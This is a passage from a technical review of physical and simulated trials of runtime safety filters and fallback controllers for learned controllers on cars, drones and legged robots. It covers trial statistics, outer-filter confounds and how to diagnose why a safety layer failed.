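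*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests its filter on a learned controller that was deliberately undertrained. In 20 runs, five in each of four traffic scenarios, the controller hit the road boundaries 364 times without the filter and never with it. With so few runs, the chance of a collision with the filter could still be as high as 14% per run (95% confidence). An undertrained network also makes many crude mistakes, and a filter that corrects those may still miss the rarer mistakes of a fully trained network.

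Physical trials in which the safety layer often has to intervene are rare. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), a learned controller drove a real F1TENTH car towards a goal past an obstacle. The team first recorded drives of the real car and widened the model's error bounds until the model covered everything the car had done. This addresses the assumption that most often threatens a safety proof, which is that the model covers the vehicle's real behaviour. The controller had trained without the safety filter, on maps slightly different from the test track. The car crashed into the obstacle without the filter, but went round it and reached the goal when the filter was on. Running the same controller with and without the filter is the right comparison, but one crash and one success are too few to estimate a crash rate.

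A controller that is still learning triggers the safety layer often, without the tester having to arrange it. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, had a network with random initial weights drive an F1TENTH car at 2 m/s and learn on the track. Before the trial, they divided the track into a fine grid of positions and headings and computed which of these states were recoverable. During the trial, the supervisor worked like a Simplex monitor, checking one step ahead ten times a second. Whenever the network's steering angle would have led to an unrecoverable state, a simple path-following controller steered the car back towards the middle of the track, and the network received a penalty of 1.

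The penalty is the only feedback the network gets, so it learns to drive in a way that doesn't trigger the supervisor. At first it rarely chose a safe angle. After 300 to 400 steps the supervisor intervened much less often, and training ended after about 800 steps, or two laps. The car never crashed, and the whole session took around ten minutes, including stops for computation. Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor, and the network completed laps both on the training track and on a second one at 1.5 m/s.

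A random network at 2 m/s would almost certainly have hit a wall without the supervisor, so this session tested the supervisor harder than many of Vanderbilt's 80 runs did. But it should count as one run, because all the demands on the supervisor came from one network, on one track, with one afternoon's calibration. Twenty-nine more sessions, each with a freshly randomised network, would take about five hours. If none of them ended in a crash, that would show with about 95% confidence that the supervisor's failure rate per session is below 10%.

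### The trials side by side

The table lists the physical trials first. Of these, only the DeepNNCar trial and the 2022 trial of action projection tested the same trained controller on the same track with and without a safety layer. Evans and colleagues removed their supervisor only after training, by which time the network was no longer the one the supervisor had protected. Where a row has two numbers separated by a slash, the first is for driving without the safety layer.

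| Trial | Setting | Arms | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musau and colleagues, conference paper | Physical, one-tenth scale | With layer | 80 | 0 |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Physical, one-tenth scale | Four networks without layer | 40 | 20 |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Physical, one-tenth scale | Network, supervisor, two blends | 10 laps per arm | Blends left the track 40% and 60% less often than the network |
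| *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* | Physical, one-tenth scale | Without / with filter | One drive described per arm | 1 / 0 |
| Evans and colleagues | Physical, one-tenth scale | With supervisor, during learning | 1 session of two laps | 0 |
| Jäger and colleagues, neural network on urban track | Physical, delivery robot | With layer | 3 | 0 departures of more than 1 m from the path |
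| Genin and colleagues | Simulated and physical, one-fifth scale | Without / with layer | – | Fewer with the layer |
| Musau and colleagues, conference paper | Simulated | With layer | 1,440 | 93 |
| Musau and colleagues, journal paper | Simulated | Without / with layer | 180 / 180 | 81 / 22 |
| *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* | Apparently simulated | Without / with filter | 30 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
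| *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* | Apparently simulated | Without / with filter | 20 / 20 | 364 / 0 |
| *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* | Apparently simulated | Without / with filter | 5 / 5 laps | 2 / 1 |
| *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, 3.5 m/s | Simulated | Planner without / with filter | 200 / 200 | 1 / 1 |

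## Trials on drones and legged robots

A car's fallback controller can brake and then wait, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a legged robot that freezes mid-stride tips over. Fallback controllers for drones and legged robots therefore have to keep controlling the vehicle for as long as the danger lasts. This makes them harder to design and verify, and a failure usually does more damage.

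### Fallback controllers that cannot just stop

A hovering drone uses the same rotors to stay up and to brake. It slows down by tilting, which turns part of its thrust sideways. If its greatest thrust is $r$ times its weight and it must not lose height, it can brake at no more than

$$a = g\sqrt{r^2 - 1},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $r = 2.6$, that is 23.5 m/s², and the drone can stop from 3 m/s within 0.19 m. With $r = 1.1$, it is 4.5 m/s², and the same stop takes 1.0 m. (These are the two thrust levels from Dao and colleagues' simulations. The formula ignores air resistance and the time the drone needs to tilt.) A drone with a damaged motor therefore has fewer recoverable states, and a monitor that still assumes full thrust will switch too late.

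A walking robot can only push against the ground where its feet are. In a standard simplified model, a robot whose body stays at height $z$ and moves at speed $v$ can stop in one step only if it puts its foot $v\sqrt{z/g}$ ahead of its body. For a body height of 0.24 m, this distance is 5.5 cm at 0.35 m/s but 48 cm at 3.1 m/s, farther than a small robot can reach. A running robot therefore needs several steps to stop, and the fallback controller has to keep it balanced throughout.

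Contact with the ground also makes it hard to compute what a legged robot can recover from. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) models a four-legged robot with 41 bodies that can touch something. Researchers have therefore often trained a second network as the fallback controller instead of verifying a simple one.

### Two drones sent to the same point

At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Llanes, Abate and Coogan flew two 700 g quadrotors with a safety filter that relies on a fallback controller (*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, 2022). The fallback controller acts like springs with friction, pulling the drones towards positions 1 m apart both horizontally and vertically.

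The software computes 100 times a second where the drones could be during the next second if the fallback controller took over now. At some moment within that second, this whole reachable set must lie inside a small region around the springs' resting position. If a command would put this at risk, the filter adjusts it. The fallback controller takes over only if the filter finds no acceptable command. The computation usually took 2.5 to 3 ms, well within the 10 ms available.

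In the flight the team describes, the drones first settled at their safe separation. After 6.1 seconds, a deliberately unsafe, hand-written controller commanded both to fly to the same point. The filter let them approach, then held them apart on either side of it.

The drones were not flown without the filter, but this hardly matters, because two drones that follow commands to occupy the same point will collide. The filter did have to act to prevent a collision, but only once, and one success is compatible with a failure rate on demand of up to 95%. The safety margin was also still shrinking towards zero when the recorded flight ended, so the drones had not yet settled at the edge of what the filter allows.

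The filter's assumptions are a bigger problem. To account for everything the model leaves out, the team allowed for an unexpected vertical acceleration of at most 0.0001 m/s², equivalent to an extra load of about 7 milligrams on a 700 g drone. The sideways allowance was 200 times smaller. The draught from the other drone's rotors almost certainly exceeded both, so the guarantee did not cover the flight meant to demonstrate it. The filter worked anyway, presumably because it corrected its errors a hundred times a second. Realistic allowances would have made the reachable sets larger, and the filter might then have kept the drones much further apart or found no acceptable command.

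### Quadrotors in place of spacecraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has a caged flight space in which quadrotors imitate the motion of spacecraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used it to test a neural network that steers one spacecraft around another to inspect it. The network had learned in simulation without safety rules. A safety filter with six control barrier functions limited the inspecting craft's speed and its distance from the other craft, which existed only in software.

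The team flew six set-ups in "open loop", meaning that the network and the filter received the position of a simulated spacecraft while the drone merely followed its path. In these flights, the drone was little more than a moving display. The team then repeated three of the set-ups in closed loop, with the drone's measured position as the input:

| Controller | Filter | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
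| Neural network | Off | Circled the other craft | Drifted towards the laboratory wall |
| Conventional controller steering into the other craft | On | Simulated craft kept its distance, drone strayed inside the limit | Both strayed inside the limit |
| Neural network | On | Circled more closely, missed some inspection points | Drifted towards the laboratory wall |

Only two of the nine flights tested the filter with a physical vehicle in the loop (the last two rows, closed loop). One of these was deliberately set up to make the filter intervene, and it ended in a violation of the 10 m minimum separation, the distance at which the two craft would touch. At the scale of this flight, 10 m in space was 15 cm in the laboratory, so small measurement errors mattered.

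By its own definition of safety, the filter failed the only test with real measurements that deliberately required it to intervene. Dunlap and colleagues point out that it still prevented the worst outcome. The craft hovered near the limit, whereas the conventional controller would have driven it to the centre of the other craft. They suggest a version of the filter that allows for disturbances, which is a sensible fix, and a few centimetres of extra margin might have been enough.

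### How an outer filter hides failures

The drones also had a second safety filter, the laboratory's own, which kept them away from the walls and each other and limited their acceleration. In both closed-loop flights with the neural network, this outer filter intervened to prevent a collision with the wall.

This was not a fault in the filter under test, because the wall was not among its limits. It allowed the craft to move 1,000 m away from the other one, or about 15 m at laboratory scale. But the comparison was still compromised, because the craft drifted towards the wall with and without the filter under test, and the laboratory's outer filter intervened both times. Nobody can tell how either flight would have continued. Dunlap and colleagues note that a smaller scale would have kept the path clear of the wall.

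The danger is greater when both filters guard against the same thing. Suppose the layer under test fails in 10 of 100 demands, and the outer filter catches nine of those failures. The testers see one crash and may conclude that the layer fails 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. In general, the crash rate per demand is

$$f_{\text{seen}} = f_{\text{inner}} \times f_{\text{outer}},$$

where $f_{\text{inner}}$ is the failure rate of the layer under test and $f_{\text{outer}}$ is the share of those failures that the outer filter misses.

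If the outer filter reacts earlier than the layer under test, the layer never has to intervene, so the trial does not test it. A permanent limit on acceleration can have the same effect by slowing a violent failure before either filter has to react, and the log would not show this.

Testers can avoid most of this by setting the outer filter's limit well beyond that of the layer under test. If the layer has to keep the drone 0.5 m from the wall and the outer filter acts at 0.2 m, any intervention by the outer filter means the layer has already failed, and should count as a failure on demand even though the drone didn't hit the wall. The outer filter also makes it practical to fly the unguarded arm of the trial.

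### A drone that gives up its course to stay in the air

In *RAYA*, Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the competing controllers fail thirty times, which few teams do. Their drone was a Crazyflie, which weighs 35 g and fits in a hand.

In RAYA, a conventional optimiser plans the flight twenty times a second and learned components protect it, which reverses the usual roles. A small neural network estimates the smallest safety margin ahead, and the optimiser treats this estimate as an extra constraint. When recovery is in doubt, a second learned component gives staying level more priority and staying on course less. RAYA is not a Simplex switch, because it has no second controller to hand over to. The team proved that the learned components cannot loosen the optimiser's existing limits, but not that the network's estimate is correct.

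Each mission was six laps of a figure of eight in the wind of two fans. In one condition, the drone carried an unexpected 3 g attachment. In the other, its front-left motor received commands 40% weaker than intended. Each of four controllers flew five missions per condition:

| Controller | Attachment: completed | Mean time to failure | Weak motor: completed | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
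| Optimiser alone | 0 of 5 | 2.4 s | 0 of 5 | 5.3 s |
| Optimiser with a control barrier function inside | 0 of 5 | 4.7 s | 0 of 5 | 14.9 s |
| Optimiser followed by a learned safety filter | 0 of 5 | 8.6 s | 0 of 5 | 8.1 s |
| RAYA | 5 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | – |

Five successes against none gives a p-value of 0.8%, which is just low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six comparisons. However, in one flight with the weak motor, RAYA's drone touched the floor in the fourth lap, recovered and finished. If contact with the floor counts as a collision, the result for that condition becomes four successes against none, and the p-value rises to 4.8%, which is not significant after the correction. RAYA's collision rate would then be one in ten, with an upper confidence bound of 39%. A lap takes about 4 seconds, so its ten missions total about four minutes of flight.

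The learned safety filter is the most interesting comparison because it used the same kind of estimate as RAYA but applied it only after the optimiser had chosen a command. No permitted command could satisfy the filter in 93% of its attempted corrections with the attachment and 98% with the weak motor. It intervened too late, as with the car whose monitor checks only the next state. This is good evidence against filters that act at the last moment, but weaker evidence against a Simplex monitor, which is supposed to switch earlier.

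The conditions also partly explain the contrast between ten and none. In 4,200 simulated flights per controller, in winds from mild to extreme, the drone survived 40.8% of the time with RAYA and 34.2% with the optimiser alone. All the controllers did about equally well in mild wind, and survival collapsed for all of them in the strongest wind. The physical flights apparently took place between these extremes, where the choice of controller matters most. They provide convincing evidence that RAYA helps under the two conditions tested, but a drone in ordinary use may rarely meet them.

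### A fallback controller that teaches

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), Cao, Mao and colleagues added a Simplex layer to a four-legged robot that continues to learn while it walks. Co-author Lui Sha helped invent Simplex.

The robot counts as safe while it points within 0.2 radians (11°) of straight ahead, turns no faster than 0.3 radians per second, keeps its body within 12 cm of the intended height of 24 cm, and moves at between zero and twice the commanded speed. The monitor combines the robot's deviations into a single number that reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. When this number reaches 0.65, the fallback controller takes over for ten control steps. The fallback is a simple linear controller that the software recalculates from a physical model of the robot in its current state. Each recalculation takes 10 to 40 ms, so the software runs them continuously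 to have a controller ready when the monitor switches.

The fallback controller also provides training examples. The learned controller's command is the sum of two parts, one from a neural network and one from a fixed formula. While the fallback controller drives, the software replaces the network's proposal in its training memory with

$$a_{\text{network}} \leftarrow a_{\text{fallback}} - a_{\text{formula}}.$$

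If the fallback controller commands 5 units and the formula supplies 2, the memory records 3 as the network's output. The network then learns as if its own output had produced the safe command.

This is surprising because in Phan and colleagues' pendulum simulations, controllers trained on safe substitute commands did badly and those trained with penalties did well. A possible explanation is that Cao and colleagues' reward already falls as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region, so the network is penalised before the switch. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on a legged robot.

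The trial compared three setups. In the first, the network controlled the robot straight from simulation, with no further learning. In the second, it learned on the robot without a safety layer for 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes of walking. The third setup was the network's first episode with the Simplex layer. In the team's plots of height and speed, the robot left the safe region in the first two setups and stayed inside it in the third.

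The first and third arms make the best comparison because they began with the same pre-trained network. Cao and colleagues attribute the unguarded failures to differences between the simulator and the real world, but a change in commanded speed may also have contributed. They lowered it from 0.6 m/s in training to 0.35 m/s on the robot to make the test harder. The trial had no arm with the fallback controller alone.

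*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) extends the method by giving the network two memories, one for its own driving and one for the fallback controller's. The closer the robot is to the edge of the safe region, the more examples come from the second memory. In a batch of five, for instance, three come from it when the danger measure is 0.6, and all five when it is 1.

The physical trial used the same three kinds of arm and 15-second episodes. The team also tested the guarded robot under three combinations of disturbances, which included random errors in the network's commands, a kick, a push from the side, a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back, and a computing fault that interrupted the control software. A video shows the robot coping with all of them. In another video, the team switched off the fallback controller in episodes 1 and 20, and the robot walked safely under the network's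 control alone in episode 20.

Mao and colleagues did test the fallback controller alone, but only in simulation. On a course with uneven ground and ice, both it and the full system reached all four waypoints without a fall or a collision. The full system took 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 for the fallback controller, and used 19% less energy. If this result holds up, the learned controller makes the robot faster but no safer than the fallback controller alone, though the comparison seems to rest on one run per method. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related design only on a simulated robot. They argue that a fallback controller designed once for a fixed model becomes unreliable when the ground changes, so theirs updates its model from the latest sensor readings.

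### Safe at every stage of learning

Both physical quadruped trials are meant to support the strong claim that the robot is safe at every stage of learning. The evidence is mostly single trajectories and videos. One trajectory that leaves the safe region is enough to show that the unguarded network is unsafe on this robot, but one that stays inside it is only weak evidence that the guarded robot is safe.

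For the guarded robot, Cao and colleagues plotted episodes 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. These episodes come from one continuous learning session, so they count as a single run, as with Evans and colleagues' racing car. Showing that fewer than 5% of sessions contain a violation would take 59 clean sessions. At five minutes each, they would require about five hours of walking, plus time for resets and battery changes. That is a lot of testing for a demonstration, but reasonable for a product.

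The word "every" therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the physical model's error stays within a known bound. The trial could have tested that assumption with little extra work. The fallback controller acts for ten control steps each time it takes over, and the software could compare the predicted and measured motion at each step. A session with fifty takeovers would provide 500 comparisons, including some from the situations in which the proof has to hold. Mao and colleagues added a mechanism that estimates the error while the robot walks and compensates when it becomes too large. Publishing those estimates would strengthen the case more than publishing another video.

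### Recovery policies with counted collisions

Researchers working on fast legged robots usually call the fallback controller a recovery policy. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a recovery policy for the Unitree Go1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, which ran at up to 3.1 m/s. Every part of the system, including the monitor and the recovery policy, is a neural network, so none of it is verified.

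The monitor estimates whether the fast controller will reach its goal without a collision. If the estimate falls outside the safe range, the software searches for the speed and turning rate that bring the robot closest to the goal while keeping the estimate within that range. The recovery policy then carries out these commands. In training, the recovery policy was allowed to put the robot's knees on the ground to brake harder.

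The team tested three versions in simulation, with 10,000 random obstacle courses per network and three separately trained networks per version:

| Version | Collisions | Ran out of time | Reached the goal | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller alone | 21.7% | 1.0% | 77.3% | 2.39 m/s |
| With monitor and recovery policy | 5.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% | 2.08 m/s |
| One controller trained to avoid collisions | 9.1% | 13.5% | 77.4% | 1.41 m/s |

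The layer prevented about three quarters of the collisions. If it caused none itself, its failure rate on demand was 26%. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points but timeouts rose by 14, so the robot typically got stuck in front of the obstacles it would otherwise have hit, instead of finishing the course. This is still a great improvement for a robot among people.

The collision rate with the layer also varied between the three trained networks, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. With 10,000 courses each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from training, and more runs with the same network would not reduce it.

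He and colleagues tested the same three versions on the physical robot in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. With the layer, the robot succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each site. The fast controller alone was quicker but collided more often. These results agree with the simulation, but at a site with one collision in ten runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 39%.

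The collision in the corridor happened because the vision network failed to detect an object in the dim light. The fast controller and the monitor both get their distances to obstacles from this network, so neither reacted. More runs in bright light would not have revealed this weakness. He and colleagues also warn that the monitor was trained only on stationary obstacles, and that the robot may be hit by anything that moves faster than it can under the recovery policy.

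A follow-up, *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, added slippery floors and loads of up to 8 kg. It reports a physical collision rate 2.36 times lower than that of He and colleagues' system, and a 20% higher speed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of collisions. For example, 26 collisions against 11 in equal numbers of runs would give this ratio and a p-value of about 2%. The result suggests that the original layer, like the braking car on a dusty floor, was less safe when the robot's physics differed from the physics in its training.

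Physical testing can also determine when the recovery policy takes over. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) started with a rule about where the robot's feet may land if it is still to recover, then adjusted the rule on the real robot while a random controller drove it. Runs used to tune a monitor can't also test it, so the evidence has to come from the learning sessions that followed.

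### Falling as an ordinary event

A fall need not count as a failure for a robot that can get up again. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a humanoid, Tiangong 3.0, in which a single learned controller walks, runs and stands up after a fall, with no separate recovery policy. The team kicked the robot 47 times while it was standing. It stayed on its feet 5 times, and it got up all 34 times that it fell while the controller remained active.

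In the other eight cases, the robot's built-in hardware protection shut it down immediately. This protection is another outer safety layer, and it probably removed some of the hardest cases from the count. Without those eight, the controller's failure rate is 0 in 34, with an upper bound of 8.4%. If all eight would have ended with the robot stuck on the ground, the rate is 8 in 42, or 19%. The second figure is the relevant one for an owner, who has to walk over and restart the robot either way.

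The humanoid also walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes without a fall. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one fall every 3.3 minutes.

### What a failure costs

The cost of failure limits a trial more than the number of runs does. To show in a direct comparison that a safety layer prevents crashes, a team must be able to afford about half a dozen crashes in the runs without it.

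Crashes cost almost nothing with a 35 g drone. A fall from 1 m releases about 0.3 joules, and Mahajan and colleagues could let 30 of their 40 flights fail. The same fall releases 7 joules for a 700 g drone, and a collision between two of them may destroy both, so it is understandable that Llanes and colleagues describe a single guarded flight. A 12 kg robot running at 3.1 m/s carries about 58 joules, but it is sturdier than a drone and doesn't fall out of the air, which may be why He and colleagues could do ten runs per site. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* points out that an operator has to help a legged robot that falls and can't get up, so such a fall takes up working time even if nothing breaks.

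Teams have found ways to make failures less damaging. Cao and colleagues defined safety by limits on height, speed and direction, which a robot can violate without falling over. This allows many more failures in the same testing time, though not every violation would have led to a fall. Dunlap and colleagues used an obstacle that existed only in software, so their drone could cross the 10 m limit without hitting anything. They could have repeated that test a hundred times using only some battery charge.

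The one serious drawback of a virtual obstacle is that no sensor has to detect it. In the Air Force and Georgia Tech flights, external cameras measured the drones' positions, so neither trial could have revealed a failure like the one in the dim corridor. A good compromise would be to use virtual obstacles for the hundreds of runs needed to estimate the layer's failure rate on demand, and real foam ones for a smaller trial with the vehicle's own sensors.

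## Finding out why a safety layer failed

When a car hits a wall with its safety layer switched on, the testers need to know what to repair. The fault may be in the map, the position estimate, the monitor, the computer's timing, the fallback controller or the brakes, and the crash looks the same from the outside whichever one failed.

### Five questions in order

With a good enough log, five questions will locate most faults:

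| Question | What the log must contain | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the hazard in the monitor's model? | The monitor's list of obstacles at each check, raw sensor data, outside video | The car hit something that was missing from the list or moved faster than the monitor assumed |
| 2. Was the position estimate right? | Estimated and externally measured positions, on one clock | The two differ by more than the monitor allowed for |
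| 3. Did the monitor decide to switch in time? | Start and finish of each check, its inputs, the predicted region, the verdict | A late verdict, or a verdict of "safe" when the car was already too close to stop |
| 4. Did the fallback controller's commands reach the motors in time? | When each command left the controller and when it arrived, plus measured speed and steering angle | A gap after the switch, or wheels that don't follow the command |
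| 5. Was the state still recoverable? | The full state at the switch, and the car's measured braking and steering limits | A replay of the fallback controller from that state ends in a collision |

The order of the questions matters because each answer affects how testers should interpret the next. If a wall was missing from the map, the monitor's "safe" output was correct for the map it had, and testers who examined the monitor first could waste a week looking for a bug in it. The question about recoverability comes last because answering it requires a replay with the true positions and delays.

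Testers shouldn't stop at the first fault they find. Suppose a car that brakes at 2 m/s² is driving towards a wall at 3 m/s. The monitor switches to braking when the estimated distance to the wall is 2.60 m, but external cameras measure 2.45 m. The braking command then takes 0.15 s to reach the motors instead of the normal 0.05 s. The car travels 0.45 m before braking starts, needs another 2.25 m to stop, and hits the wall at 1 m/s. Without the position error, the car would have had the full 2.60 m and still hit the wall at 0.6 m/s, but with the normal delay it would have stopped 5 cm short, even from 2.45 m. The delay is therefore more urgent to fix, even though the testers found the position error first.

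The racing car of Musau and colleagues at Vanderbilt University illustrates the first question. Its monitor relied on positions of the walls and traffic cones that were supplied in advance. If somebody had left a box on the track, the monitor would have rated a collision course with it as safe. The fallback controller steers by laser scanner and might well have avoided the box, but the monitor would not have switched to that controller.

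The log should also record when each measurement was taken and when the software used it. The Vanderbilt car's laser scanner delivers data 40 times a second and its camera 20 times. A camera image can therefore be 50 ms old before the next one arrives, and at 1.5 m/s the car travels 7.5 cm in that time.

### Why the longest observed time is not the worst case

The Vanderbilt monitor has 25 ms for each check, half of the car's control period. It first computes a coarse prediction, then repeats the computation with steps half as long each time, so each round takes about twice as long as the last. It stops when it estimates that the next round won't finish in the time left.

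On the car's onboard computer, a check took about 10 ms on average with this allowance. Musau and colleagues also recorded the longest check in each run and averaged these maxima for each combination of controller and speed. The highest average was 31.6 ms. The car ran an ordinary operating system and missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines overall, mostly in runs with a stricter allowance of 10 ms. With 25 ms, it missed at most 0.07%, or about one check per one-minute run.

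These misses seem to be overruns of the allowance rather than the full 50 ms period. In one set of runs with the 10 ms allowance, the monitor missed 0.58% of its deadlines, and its longest checks averaged only 10.9 ms. An overrun of 0.9 ms would do little harm.

The longest delay was more than 31.6 ms, because that figure is the average of the maximum delays in five runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms. If four of the runs had maxima of about 24 ms, as the calmer configurations did, the fifth must have reached about 62 ms, which is longer than the control period. Someone investigating a crash needs the longest delay itself, which the average doesn't show.

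Even the true maximum check time in a trial could be exceeded in later runs. Five one-minute runs contain about 6,000 checks. If all of them had finished within 50 ms, the rate of late checks could still be as high as one in 2,000, or one every 100 seconds, by the rule of three (95% confidence).

The time a check takes also depends on the test conditions. The Vanderbilt algorithm stops a round of computation as soon as it finds an overlap with an obstacle, and on the narrow physical track it found overlaps constantly. Musau and colleagues note that checks generally take longer when the car is safer. In simulation, on a wider track and a different computer, checks took about 15 ms on average, and the monitor missed 2.6% to 2.8% of its deadlines with the same 25 ms allowance.

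The team also ran the learned controllers on a separate computer, because the vision network needed too much of the onboard computer's capacity. This made it easier to compare the controllers fairly, but it removed a likely cause of delays, so a car that runs everything on one computer needs its own timing test.

Finding the true worst-case time requires analyzing every path through the program and everything that competes with it for the processor. Musau and colleagues considered this analysis too difficult for their software. A real-time operating system, which lets engineers give urgent tasks priority, would make such delays easier to control.

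Investigators need timings for the steps after the monitor's decision as well as for the monitor itself. In the crashes of Desai and colleagues' simulated drone, the delay came after the switch, so a log that ended with the monitor's decision would have pointed to the wrong component.

### Model error and the cost of caution

Even a monitor that runs on schedule can decide too late if its prediction is wrong. To check this, testers rerun the prediction with the commands that reached the motors and compare it with the measured path. If the car left the predicted region, the model's error bounds were too narrow. If the car stayed inside the region until the crash, testers should check the prediction horizon, which may have been too short to reach the wall.

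Musau and colleagues validated their model of the physical car with a mean squared error of 0.0007, but safety depends on the largest error, which can be high even when the average is low. Their model also ignores sideways slip, a simplification that is reasonable at low speed but less so in a fast bend on a dusty floor.

In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor about 59% heavier than its model. The standard safety filter, which predicts what the fallback controller could still do, intervened too late, and the drone sank below its minimum height. Extra weight can cause this by making the filter overestimate how quickly the drone can stop descending. For example, if the rotors can lift twice the weight in the model, the filter predicts that the fallback controller will slow a descent at 9.8 m/s². The heavier drone slows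 at only 2.5 m/s², so it needs almost four times the height to stop.

The obvious repair is to allow for more error. Musau and colleagues measured the cost of this in simulation, with the vision network as the learned controller. They gave the monitor wider and wider ranges for the constants in its model, first with the car's exact position and then with an estimate from its sensors:

| Allowed parameter error | Share of control, exact position | Share of control, estimated position |
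|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 1.6% |

With the exact position, an allowance of 10% did not reduce how often the learned controller drove. At 45%, it still drove 38% of the time with the exact position, but hardly at all with the estimated one. The positioning software keeps a set of possible positions, and the monitor has to allow for each of them. Between the first row and the last, the total area of the predicted region grew about 16-fold with the exact position and about 240-fold with the estimate.

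It is therefore worth measuring the car's constants before widening the bounds. A team that knows them to within 10% can allow for the error cheaply. A team that has to allow for 45% has effectively built a car for the fallback controller. (The table covers only the cost. Musau and colleagues give no collision counts for these settings, so it is unclear how much safety each extra allowance provided.)

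The other common repair is a longer prediction horizon. In the Vanderbilt simulations, this removed the remaining collisions, but the fallback controller did much more of the driving. Musau and colleagues explain in the conference paper that they needed a longer horizon because the simulator's friction differed from the real car's. The longer horizon compensated for this model error but did not correct it. Jäger and colleagues also had to adjust the horizon when their physical robot behaved differently from its model. They would like to include wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the verification instead of tuning the horizon.

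The example car shows why correcting the braking value would be better than extending the horizon. If the car brakes at only 1.5 m/s², extending the horizon from 0.85 s to 1.1 s covers the 3.30 m it needs to stop from 3 m/s. But at 1.5 m/s, the same horizon makes the monitor intervene 1.65 m from the wall, when the car needs only 0.90 m. Correcting the braking value gives the right distance at both speeds.

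A longer horizon also gives errors more time to grow. Daş and colleagues derive a bound on the distance between the predicted and the true path. If the model's error pushes the prediction off course at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the bound after time $\tau$ is

$$\delta(\tau) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\left(e^{\lambda \tau} - 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ limits how fast neighbouring paths can separate. With $\lambda = 2$ per second, doubling the horizon from 1 to 2 seconds makes the necessary margin 8.4 times as large. This bound can be far too cautious, and Daş and colleagues mention tighter ones for some kinds of vehicle. Their own method estimates the drone's mass and other constants during the flight and reduces the margin as the estimates improve. In their simulated example, it kept the heavy drone within its limits.

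### Rapid switching

Sometimes the log contains dozens of switches within a few seconds. If the two controllers steer to opposite sides of a cone and alternate every 50 ms, the steering motor can't follow either, and the car hits the cone just as it would with blended commands.

Musau and colleagues prevent this with a minimum *dwell time*. Once the fallback controller takes over, it stays in control until the monitor has rated the learned controller's commands safe for 25 control periods in a row (1.25 s). In the later racing simulations, they used 30 periods (1.5 s).

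The rule delays only the return to the learned controller. If a programmer mistakenly applied it in both directions, the car could travel 3.75 m at 3 m/s before the fallback controller was allowed to take over. A log of the monitor's verdict and the active controller in each period would make this mistake easy to spot.

A dwell time also makes false alarms expensive. With the 25-period rule, the learned controller drives only if about 25 checks in a row have come out safe. If the monitor rejects each command with probability $q$, independently of the others, the learned controller's share of control is roughly

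$$(1-q)^{25}.$$

The learned controller drives 78% of the time if the monitor rejects 1% of its commands, but only 28% if the monitor rejects 5%. Real rejections come in clusters, so the learned controller loses less driving time for the same number of rejections. Still, it can have a low share of control even when the monitor accepts most of its commands. This is easy to check if the log includes the verdict on every command the learned controller proposes, even while the fallback controller is driving.

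The best dwell time depends on the fallback controller. In the racing simulations, the fallback controller was so slow that each intervention let an opponent behind gain at least 0.3 m. If the switches recur at intervals only slightly longer than the dwell time, the learned controller is probably repeating the same mistake each time it regains control. A longer dwell time would then reduce the number of switches in the log without removing their cause.

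### Collisions that nothing could prevent

Another car may swerve so abruptly that every path open to the vehicle ends in a collision. Roboticists call such situations *inevitable collision states*. They are worse than unrecoverable states, in which the vehicle's fallback controller can't keep it safe but a different controller might. If the fallback controller can only brake, a car may be in an unrecoverable state even though it could still steer around the obstacle.

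To tell these cases apart, the testers can work backwards from the impact. They replay the drive from earlier and earlier moments until the fallback controller avoids the collision, and then repeat this with the best manoeuvre they can find. The result points to the repair:

- If the monitor switched while the fallback controller could still have avoided the collision, the fault came after the switch, for example in the delivery of the commands or in the brakes.
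- If the monitor switched later than that, although the sensors had detected the hazard early enough, the monitor or its model needs repair.
- If only another manoeuvre could have helped by the time the hazard was detectable, the car needs a better fallback controller.
- If no manoeuvre could have helped by then, the testers have to look at how the car got into that situation.

The last case still often leads to a useful repair. Suppose an obstacle appears from behind a corner, 1 m ahead of a car driving at 3 m/s. With a total delay of 0.1 s and braking at 2 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s. If it had been driving at 1.8 m/s, it would have stopped in time. The monitor could have prevented the collision by treating the hidden area as possibly occupied and limiting the speed before the corner.

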